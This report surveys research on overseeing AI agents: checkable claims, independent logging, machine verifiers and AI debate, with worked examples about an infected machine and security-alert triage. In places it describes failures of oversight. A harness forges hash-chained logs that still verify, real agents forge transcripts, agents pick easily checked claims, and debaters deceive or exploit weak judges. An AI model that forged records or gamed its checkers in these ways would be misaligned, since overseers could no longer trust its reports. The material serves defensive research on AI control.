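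The evidence that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups, and of its six parts, only frustration was lower with the adviser. Heart rates were also somewhat lower, but the difference was right at the threshold of significance in one test and not significant in another.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same data. Its abstract says that situation awareness increased, but the main finding, reported in the results section, is that it was lower with the adviser. The results also show that the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups, despite the faster reactions.

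Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the adviser, and that working through a full procedure takes longer but teaches the operator more about the fault. Eye-tracking partly supports this, since people with the adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. But Abbas and colleagues found that participants who acknowledged the adviser's suggestions more often tended to have higher SPAM scores, while those whose settings departed further from the suggestions tended to have lower scores. Blind reliance therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because if it were, the people who followed the adviser most closely should have understood least.

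Perhaps the better-informed participants recognised good advice and accepted it. People who found the suggestions easier to understand also had higher scores, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, a quick recovery may leave less time to learn about the fault. An experiment could test this by giving some people only the recommended setting and others the reasons for it as well. These correlations come from about 25 people and can't show which explanation is right.

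Some evidence suggests that understanding matters for performance. When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaire responses to their logistic regression, people who rated their situation awareness higher were less likely to make errors. But participants filled in the questionnaire after each scenario, so doing well may well have led them to rate their awareness higher.

### When to use the adviser

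Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use an adviser when they don't have time for the full procedure, and that they be encouraged to follow the procedure when they do. This seems reasonable for a single fault such as the failed nitrogen supply. It is harder to apply to an alarm flood, when operators have the least time but this adviser showed no clear benefit. That may be partly because its model of the plant was limited. A current AI system could probably interpret more of the alarms together, so the result from the third scenario is weak evidence of how good such advice could be.

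Better advice would not necessarily improve operators' understanding. Operators who rarely need to diagnose faults get less practice and may be less able to help when the AI is wrong. Analysts in a security operations center can similarly come to rely on their tools.

In this experiment the participants carried out every action themselves. Abbas and colleagues propose a system that could take control and ask the operator to approve an automatic recovery when it detects that she is overloaded or predicts that she is likely to fail. That could prevent accidents, but she would have to decide whether to approve the plan when she was least able to judge it. If the plan needed approval within a minute, she might have little choice but to accept it.

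Regulators have begun to address AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises companies to teach staff about the risks, test AI models continuously, maintain oversight and include AI in their plans for incidents. A plant could put part of this into practice with drills in which the AI adviser is sometimes wrong and sometimes switched off. Response times would show whether operators can still run the plant without it, and questions during the drill would show whether they understand what is happening.

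## Turning the agent's account into checkable claims

At Milford Haven, a narrow check on whether any liquid was leaving the vessel could have exposed the false valve reading. An overseer can likewise break an agent's report into claims to check against named records. She then needs a few records instead of 100 million, and she doesn't have to take the agent's word for them.

### What a claim has to specify

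Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a method from professional auditors, who settle their criteria and evidence before they test anything. For an auditor to check a claim about an agent, someone must first specify four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

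"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these.

An auditor can judge a claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. The claim that every action met a policy is contradicted if reliable records show that an action broke the policy. It is supported if the records can be shown to include every action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao's example is a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments sent in March 2026, under a policy that requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact file in advance. The agent writes one log, a server that issues approvals writes another, and the mail gateway writes a third. The records are invented, but they show how the verdicts work.

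| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings don't record what the agent sent |
| All three logs agree about one email | That email complied | The rest of March still needs checking |
| Someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the complete approvals log has no matching entry | Claim contradicted | The policy requires an approval from the server, and one violation is enough |
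| The agent's log mentions no approval for an email, and the approvals log for that hour is missing | That email undecidable | An approval may have existed |
| The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have used the same account |

### Why support needs an independent record

Suppose two histories of March would leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one of them. Anyone who reads only those records must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in one case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Zhao uses this argument to prove that a claim of this kind can be supported only if the evidence meets three conditions.

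A claim that the agent took no forbidden action can be checked only if an independent record covers the agent's actions. The agent must neither write this record nor be able to change it. If the agent's own log is the only evidence, the agent could take a forbidden action and leave it out, and the log would be the same as if the claim were true.

The evidence must also tie each approval to the details of the action. If a policy requires a person to approve cutting off any machine, an approval to "isolate suspicious machines" doesn't show that anyone agreed to cut off machine H. An approval that appears only in the agent's log doesn't show that a person gave it. One approval can still cover several machines if it names each of them.

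The auditor must check that a log is complete as well as unaltered. Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent. They made its harness, the software that runs the agent, write false records linked by a hash chain. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the harness had computed it from the false entries. None of the 16 agent frameworks they inspected kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

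Careful reading doesn't make up for this. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and gave readers both the altered and the original versions. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers then had software compare other records with a ledger kept outside the harness. On a previously unseen set, it flagged 64 of 66 alterations and none of the 84 unaltered records.

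Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. But METR found after the Hugging Face break-in that real agents had forged parts of their transcripts. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent. Showing a contradiction is easier, because one well-documented action and a complete log of approvals can be enough.

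### Machine H, claim by claim

The claim "H has malware" is too broad to look up, so the overseer can break the case into narrower claims, each with a record that would settle it. In the table, A is the outside address that H contacted.

| Claim | Record that settles it | If H has malware | If H is checking for updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| H contacted A 360 times between 02:00 and 08:00 | Connection records for H | True | True |
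| The contacts were a minute apart | Connection records for H | True | True |
| H had not contacted A in the previous 90 days | Older connection records for H | True | True |
| No other machine contacted A that day | Connection records for all 5,000 machines | True | True |
| An administrator installed a new program on H at 01:58 | Log of the server that distributes software | Probably false | True |
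| That program made the connections to A | Log on H that links connections to programs | False | True |
| A belongs to the program's maker | The maker's published list of addresses | False | True |

A query run on that day's connection records settles the claim about the number of contacts:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM connections
WHERE source = 'H' AND destination = 'A'
AND time >= '02:00' AND time < '08:00'
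```

If the result is 360, the claim is true. But all four claims about connections are true under both explanations, and an agent with only connection records would offer those four. The Los Alamos records, for example, had fields for devices and ports but none for the program responsible.

Suppose the overseer initially thinks malware and an update check are equally likely. After she verifies the four claims about connections, the chance of malware is still 50%. Now suppose an installation record like this one exists in 95% of update cases and 5% of malware cases. Finding the record lowers the chance of malware to 5%.

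### True claims and sufficient claims

A set of claims is sufficient for a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the claims are. The last three claims in the table are nearly sufficient for "H is only checking for updates", but they would all still be true if intruders had tampered with the program before its maker released it. Comparing the file with the maker's published fingerprint would reveal tampering on the way to H, but not tampering before release. Whether a set of claims looks sufficient therefore depends on which other explanations someone has thought of.

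*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI critic to look for such gaps. The critic tries to describe a situation in which every check passes but the conclusion is false. For example, if the only checks for malware were the four about connections, a harmless program looking for software updates would pass them all. The critic also looks for checks that are too strict. A rule that malware must make contact exactly every 60 seconds would wrongly clear malware that varies its timing.

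Sun and colleagues tested their system on 36 computer tasks for which an agent had made five attempts, some successful and some not. It ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, in 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a method that used the same AI model to score transcripts. Counting ties as successes may favour a system that sorts attempts into a few grades. The scoring method also did better, at about 28 of 36, when its developers tested it with a different model.

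A company can go further and decide in advance which sets of claims are sufficient. In an example from *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a report of a software flaw is ready for investigation when it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a reviewed advisory. A separate program records each check and rejects any conclusion that lacks a complete set. Because the rules are fixed before the first check, nobody can loosen them after a check fails.

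The test used 480 tasks built from public records, such as clinical trial registrations and company filings. An agent that could see the rules and its own results still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of tasks. With the separate program the rate was zero, but this was guaranteed because conclusions were marked against the same rules. The agent ran on an old, fairly small model, and a current one would probably follow the rules more often.

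A drawback of refusing conclusions was that agents often stopped before finding a stronger conclusion that the evidence would have justified. With refusal alone, the average score for justified conclusions was 30.1 out of 100. It rose to 45.5 when the program suggested which checks to do next, and to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks, when the program ran the remaining checks itself.

For machine H, the rules might allow the agent to report malware only if the program behind the connections matches a known malicious file, or if A is a known controller and no approved program explains the traffic. With connection records alone, the agent could report only "unexplained regular contact". It might still disconnect H as a precaution, but the overseer would know that no one had confirmed malware.

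### Checking claims by machine

Once a claim is specific enough, software can do much of the checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, in which each claim comes with a type of evidence and a locator, meaning the exact place where the evidence should be. To check a claim that an account lookup returned $200, software retrieves the recorded result and rejects the claim if the figure is $250. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate AI model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. For the number of contacts by H, the locator could be the query above, which the software would run again.

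SAURON was tested on 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent, with a failure planted in one run of each pair. It detected 97% of the failures and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. On 2,586 criteria that people had labelled, its F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best earlier system. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. If one run in 1,000 had a failure like the planted ones, only about 5% of SAURON's flags would be correct, because clean runs would so greatly outnumber failed ones.

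Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a single score for reports on computer incidents. Claims that a tool observed directly get more weight than claims that a model inferred. The score is

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where G is the total weight of claims that the evidence supports, U of those it doesn't support and X of those it contradicts. K covers valid additional findings that conflict with nothing else in the report, and ρ sets the penalty for contradictions.

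If ρ and every claim's weight are 1, a report with eight supported claims and two contradicted ones scores 0.8. Leaving out the two contradicted claims would raise the score to 1, so Kamelhar keeps them in the calculation. But a report containing only the four true claims about H's connections would also score 1, because the formula doesn't measure whether the claims are sufficient. Kamelhar tested the method on claims about encyclopedia articles, so how well it would work on telemetry is unclear.

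### Strict and lenient checkers

Checking is harder when a claim comes without a locator. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied numbers in research papers written by AI agents and tried to trace each one to the experiment it was supposed to describe. Of the 211 numerical results that people labelled, 53 weren't traceable. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but came from something else, such as a different experiment or a single run that the paper reported as an average.

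Searching the files for the number is therefore a poor test. A search for "360" in a company's logs would also find many matches unrelated to H. The strict checker instead compares the words around the number in the paper with the result's label in the files. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the claim only if the real number matches better than all of them.

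| Method | Traceable claims accepted | Untraceable claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Find the number anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Strict checker | 49% | 13% |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5.5) | 95% | 36% |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the strict checker certifies only about a third of traceable claims, after adjusting for the extra certified claims in the sample. It's therefore a mistake to treat an uncertified claim as false. In a separate confirmation sample, people found that 19 of 31 uncertified claims were traceable.

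The language model accepts far more true claims than the strict checker, but also nearly three times as many untraceable ones. Of the 52 claims both accepted, 51 were traceable. An overseer could accept those claims and use the model to decide which of the others a person should examine first. Requiring the agent to give a locator for every claim would help more, because much of the strict checker's difficulty is in finding the right source.

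### Telemetry built for checking

A locator doesn't help if the log has gaps nobody can see. When an ordinary log has no entry for an installation on H, either nobody installed anything or the entry was lost. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a format that distinguishes the two. Each source numbers its records, signs them in batches and links each batch to the one before. A collector regularly stores the latest number separately, so if someone deletes the end of the log, the last remaining number will be lower than the stored one.

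Before anyone uses the records, software checks the period in question and marks it as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap. As He and Yu prove, if a search of a complete period finds no matching event, the system observed and accepted no such event. If the records have a gap from 01:40 to 02:10, the claim that nobody installed software on H that night is undecidable, however many other records survive.

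Their prototype detected all 500 alterations they made to stored records. At 100 million records a day, the volume on machine H's network, it would need about 1.8 gigabytes of storage, compared with 51 for a common text-based format. The new records also raised an older Claude model's F1 score for diagnosing 120 planted faults from 0.87 to 0.95.

The guarantee doesn't cover activity that no software was set up to record, or a source that intruders control. If malware controls H, it could stop H from recording which program made the connections. The log on the server that distributes software is better evidence of an installation, as long as neither the malware nor the agent can alter it. Zhao recommends a similar arrangement for an agent's own actions. A component outside the agent's control, such as a firewall, would carry out and record each order to cut off a machine.

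### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric identification systems, which must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

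Article 14 covers human oversight. By Zhao's summary, the people who oversee a system must be in a position to know where it falls short, and must keep in mind the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither duty applies yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and one that only protects office computers probably wouldn't.

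Article 12 also doesn't specify who must write the logs or which records would settle a particular claim. A company could keep extensive logs written entirely by the agent's own harness and still have no way to check them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because they miss how people exercised oversight. For example, a record that someone clicked "approve" doesn't show that they understood what they were approving.

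### Where checking breaks down

Some events are never recorded. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, sometimes rejected a model's reply without recording the reply or the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs, and only because they had kept their own ledger. Even an independent record covers only the events that have to pass through it. On machine H, someone could run a program from a USB stick without installing it. The installation log would be complete and would correctly show that nothing had been installed, even though a new program was running.

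A record can also be complete but wrong, because a sensor failed or someone falsified it. At Milford Haven, the control system showed the valve as open when it was not. Khosravi and Huo prove that, if their program works as intended, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most the chance of a wrong rule plus the chance of a wrong observation. Both kinds of error happen in practice. When a language model judged some of the evidence, 4.6% of tasks ended in an unjustified conclusion. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement reduced this to 0.8%, but the system also reached slightly fewer of the conclusions it could have justified.

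In another test, a model turned a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into rules but left out deadline extensions. Of the 70 unjustified conclusions that followed, 55 involved trials that had filed for an extension.

Even small clock errors can matter. The installation on H at 01:58 seems to explain contacts that began at 02:00. But if the two systems' clocks could differ by five minutes, the contacts may have begun before the installation, in which case the update program could not have caused them.

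Other questions require judgement. Records can show that the agent cut H off at 08:01 and that H's user lost two days of work, but not whether the precaution was worth it. Zhao also considers a person's intentions and understanding uncheckable, along with rules such as "disclose no identifying information", which depend on what a text means. A company can turn part of such a rule into checkable claims, for example by listing names that must not appear in an email, but the email might still identify someone by description.

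An agent that chooses its own claims may choose ones that are easy to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar risk when an AI judge chose what to examine. The judge checked only two or three aspects of traceability in each paper, mostly for headline numbers, and papers by Claude Opus 5.5 usually passed. But a strict checker could certify only 14% of all the numbers in those papers, compared with 63% in papers by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suspect that the headline numbers were much more reliable than the rest, but they need more labelled examples to confirm this.

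Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing the work between two parts of their system. One lists the claims in the agent's report. The other works out what a successful result requires without access to that report, so the agent can't lower the standard. For machine H, a company could similarly require the agent to identify the program behind any suspicious traffic before it reports malware. The agent could then no longer rely on the four claims about connections, but a fixed list of questions would still miss an explanation that nobody had considered.

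## Debate before a judge who cannot see the source

A second AI with access to the records and a reason to prove the agent wrong might find an explanation that a fixed list of questions misses. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. One debater wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

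"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters discuss where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the debater for Alaska points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until it reaches something she can judge for herself, so she doesn't have to compare every possible holiday.

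Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't simply trust it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. In consultancy about machine H, the agent would argue that H has malware and answer the overseer's questions. In a debate, a second AI would argue that H is only checking for updates. At least one system for sorting security alerts already uses an adversary and a judge.

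### Why researchers hide a story from the judge

In several experiments, the debaters can read a short story, but the judge sees only their arguments and some brief quotations. This is the closest laboratory match to unreadable telemetry because the judge, like the overseer of machine H's guardian, could answer the question if she had the evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by contrast, the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, and the difficulty is telling whether the answer is correct.

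The match is far from exact. The stories in the first of these experiments averaged about 27,700 characters, which most people could read in about twenty minutes. Both debaters had the complete text, nobody had tampered with it, and the judge could understand any sentence quoted from it. A 250-character quotation was nearly 1% of an average story, whereas 100 connection records are a millionth of one day's data on H's network.

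### Three premises, and how they fit sensor data

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For this to be true, a false answer must have a weak point, the opponent must be able to find it, and the judge must recognise it when shown it. If so, debaters who lie will lose, so training debaters to win should make them honest.

A story often contains a sentence that contradicts the false answer, but telemetry may contain no such record. H's 360 contacts fit malware and an update check equally well, so two debaters with only the connection records could argue indefinitely. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating a coin toss whose result is never revealed. The evidence may also exist only as a pattern across many records. In the password-guessing campaign that Microsoft described, no single failed sign-in refuted the claim that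 nothing was wrong.

An AI opponent should often find the weak point more easily than the overseer, since it can search millions of records. But it needs access to the right ones. An opponent limited to connection records could not find the installation on H, however strong its incentive to win.

The judge's job is easy if the dispute comes down to a line such as "01:58, program installed on H", but much harder if it comes down to a few hundred encrypted bytes or a vibration reading. She would then need another derived view to interpret the evidence, and the debaters could argue about that view too.

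A debate can reduce how much the judge has to examine. Irving and colleagues describe a method for settling a disputed count by repeated halving. Suppose the agent says that 40,000 of the day's 100 million records show suspicious contacts, and the opponent says this is too many. The agent must divide its total between the first 50 million records and the rest. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and the opponent chooses which to challenge. After 27 halvings they disagree about a single record, and the judge looks only at that one. A database query is quicker if software can recognise a suspicious contact, so the method is more useful when each record calls for human judgement.

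### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The main hidden-story experiments used AI models that are now outdated, but they remain the clearest tests of the idea. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly student debaters, to act as both debaters and judges. Each judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science fiction story. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round.

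With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). In the debates, they saw only about 3.5% of the story. Perfect judges would probably have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had errors.

The difference is larger for false answers alone. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 16% for dishonest debaters. Judges' overall accuracy of 74% with advisers implies that they wrongly rejected about 12% of honest advisers, slightly fewer than the 16% of honest debaters who lost, so debate helped by exposing false answers.

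That drawback could matter in practice, because a working agent is presumably right much more than half the time. Suppose 95 of its 100 decisions are correct and a judge reviews them all with 84% accuracy. She would overturn about four of the five mistakes, but also about 15 correct decisions. Only about one in five of the decisions she overturned would have been wrong, because the agent makes so few mistakes. A judge who knew the agent's record should do better, since she would probably ask for stronger evidence before overturning anything.

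Michael and colleagues found no gain from debate over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it was poor at defending false answers. In consultancy, where it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

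Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument and a model picked the most persuasive. Both human and AI judges were then clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Selecting for persuasiveness also made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, as one would expect if true answers are easier to defend against an opponent.

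In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael went further and trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates. The table gives the share of correct judgements in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Debaters and advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
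| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Small Llama 3 model | AI | Not tested | 68% | 77% |

### Evidence for both sides, or rebuttal?

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears the case for both answers, and each debater can respond to the other. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues tested two intermediate arrangements on 433 questions. Accuracy rose from 68% in consultancy to 72% when the judge assessed two opposed advisers separately and software averaged the results. It rose to 75% when the judge read both advisers together, although neither had seen the other's case, and to 77% in full debate.

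Seven of the nine points came without any rebuttal. Judges were also as accurate after debates with a single turn, which left no chance to reply, as after debates with two. Even the last two points may have come from how the models were trained. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start, while the advisers seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves.

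An overseer could get much of this benefit without rebuttals by asking one system for the best evidence that H has malware and another for the best evidence that it doesn't, then reading the two side by side. Rebuttals may help more with better debaters. The Llama model was small, and in the earlier experiment judges rated people well above GPT-4 at answering their opponents' arguments.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

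*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) replaced the hidden story with a hidden picture, which is closer to sensor data. The judge was a language model that couldn't process images, so showing it the picture would not have helped. When two vision models gave different answers to a question about a picture, each described the picture to the judge and, unlike the debaters in the earlier experiments, defended the answer it had reached itself.

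On the disputed questions, the weakest vision model was right 30.7% of the time. The judge was right 46.5% of the time after questioning that model alone, and 59.3% after debates between it and other models. The strongest model was right 55.0% of the time, and the judge was right 59.9% of the time after questioning it alone and 60.5% after its debates, so adding an opponent barely helped. Much of the improvement from debate with the weakest model probably came from the judge hearing better models.

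Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, again used stories hidden from the judge. They repeatedly selected and rewrote instructions for debaters, keeping either those that won debates or those that helped the judge find the right answer. On new questions, the instructions selected for winning did as well as the others or better. This supports the hope that competition favours good evidence, though some tests used as few as three questions. In one run the paper describes in detail, openly deceptive strategies overtook those based on reason in the last two of 20 rounds of selection.

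In the most recent large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with nothing hidden from the judge. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

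The improvement after debate is better supported than the advantage over a single adviser. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point difference in their final scores could be due to chance.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant change), and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for using cheap AI judges on the thousands of decisions that people have no time to review. It may matter less when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues note that earlier studies found debate helped in that situation, but didn't consistently beat a judge working alone when the judge and debaters had the same information.

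A judge's confidence can help identify which cases need more work. In this study, people who had read debates were correct in 61% of all their judgements, and in 74% of those they made with at least 75% confidence. In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, judgements made with that much confidence were correct 94% of the time and covered about two-thirds of the questions.

### Quotations the judge can trust

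All the hidden-story experiments in the table gave the judge some text she knew to be genuine. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software compared every quotation with the story and marked it verified or unverified. Without these marks, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues say that their results are limited to debates with verifiable evidence.

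AI judges did best when they read only the quotations, worse when they read quotations and arguments together, and worst when they read only the arguments. Adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations therefore helped the dishonest side. Some AI judges also believed unverified quotations even after being told not to, so removing these quotations may be safer than labeling them.

For logs, a debater could give a locator, as in SAURON. Software that neither debater controls could then fetch the record from an independent store or run the query there, so the judge would see the installation record itself rather than a debater's description of it.

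Sensor streams need further safeguards. A debater could choose three unusual seconds from a day of vibration readings, or stretch a chart's scale until normal vibration looked alarming. The judge's own software should therefore draw the chart and include the readings before and after the chosen ones, the sensor's identity and its last calibration. Even then, the judge would know only what the sensor reported. At Milford Haven, the control system showed the shut valve as open, so even an exact quotation from it would have repeated the error.

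It is also hard for a debater to show that something didn't happen by quoting the source. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs debated which handwritten digit was in an image hidden from the judge, and revealed six of its pixels between them. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. But the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, not blank ones. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. If blank pixels had been allowed, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing one where part of the 8 should have been.

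An ordinary log has the same limitation. To cite a log as evidence that no installation took place, a debater would need one that shows whether it is complete, such as He and Yu's.

### When both debaters miss the same thing

Two copies of a model are likely to share many blind spots, so the second copy may add little protection. A debate that begins only when two models disagree, as in the experiment with pictures, would never cover the mistakes they both make.

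Researchers can require the opponent to argue the other side whatever it concludes, as Michael and colleagues did. This makes it search for contrary evidence, but it may not know where to look. Using a different model for the opponent should help more, and so should giving it records that the agent didn't use. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that mixing models helps, though they tested this with judges rather than debaters. Groups of seven varied AI judges improved from 58% to 64% after discussing a debate, while groups of seven copies of one model did not improve.

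### When the false answer is more convincing

A skilled liar may beat an honest but clumsy opponent. In 46% of the debates with human debaters that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters should make fewer such mistakes, but they should also lie better. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may not have found the most effective strategies.

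Genuine evidence doesn't help if the judge ignores it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges that could look at the picture the answers were about. Seeing the picture improved their accuracy by less than five percentage points, and they tended to prefer the answer that looked more informative. When the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges were right only about 55% of the time.

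More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues. This trend is encouraging but may not continue. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. A company that relied on debate would need to keep testing its judges on cases with known answers.

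### When there is no short refutation

Some false claims take a long time to disprove. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which each debater can reveal N facts about the world. If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and the judge will reach the truth, but with even one more fact the result can be completely wrong.

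Take the claim that all 5,000 machines on H's network are clean. If it is true, an honest debater who could reveal only one machine at a time would need 5,000 turns to prove it, and the opponent would not have to help. In a real debate, the judge could require the opponent to name an infected machine, and a single investigation might settle the matter. The debaters in the model can't make claims like this, and Kovařík and Carey think this ability is probably critical to debate's success.

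A dishonest debater can also raise one plausible suspicion after another, each of which takes the honest debater at least a turn to answer. A judge who runs out of patience may go with her first impression. An argument can even have so many steps that the honest debater can't find the mistake despite knowing there is one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), honest debaters can win in this setup with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, under certain stability assumptions, which roughly require that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. A case built from thousands of faint clues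 in network traffic might well fail that condition.

Sometimes the judge should not reach a verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and successfully argues why. If the only evidence about machine H is its connection records, a debater who does this should win, and the overseer would know she needs the installation record before deciding.

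## Adversarial review of security alerts

Security alerts offer a practical test of whether a second AI can catch another AI's mistakes. Each alert needs triage, a quick decision to close it or escalate it to a person for deeper investigation. If an AI agent closes an alert from a real attack, probably nobody will look at it again. If the agent escalates too many harmless alerts, it saves the analysts little work.

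In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied how agents get these decisions wrong, then added an adversary and a judge. Their system missed far fewer attack alerts than the original agents, but the adversary and the judge did not cause the improvement.

### Five ways to investigate an alert

Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network data through Wazuh, a live system for collecting and searching logs. In the data, an intruder looks for hidden pages on a web server, scans its WordPress software for weaknesses and later tries to gain higher privileges. An agent starts with one alert and has to find any other evidence itself. It can search for related alerts, events involving a particular user or address, and unusual patterns.

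The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. All five methods ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and differed only in how they organised its work. Some counts below are calculated from the rates that Tsegai and colleagues published.

| Method | How the model investigates | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
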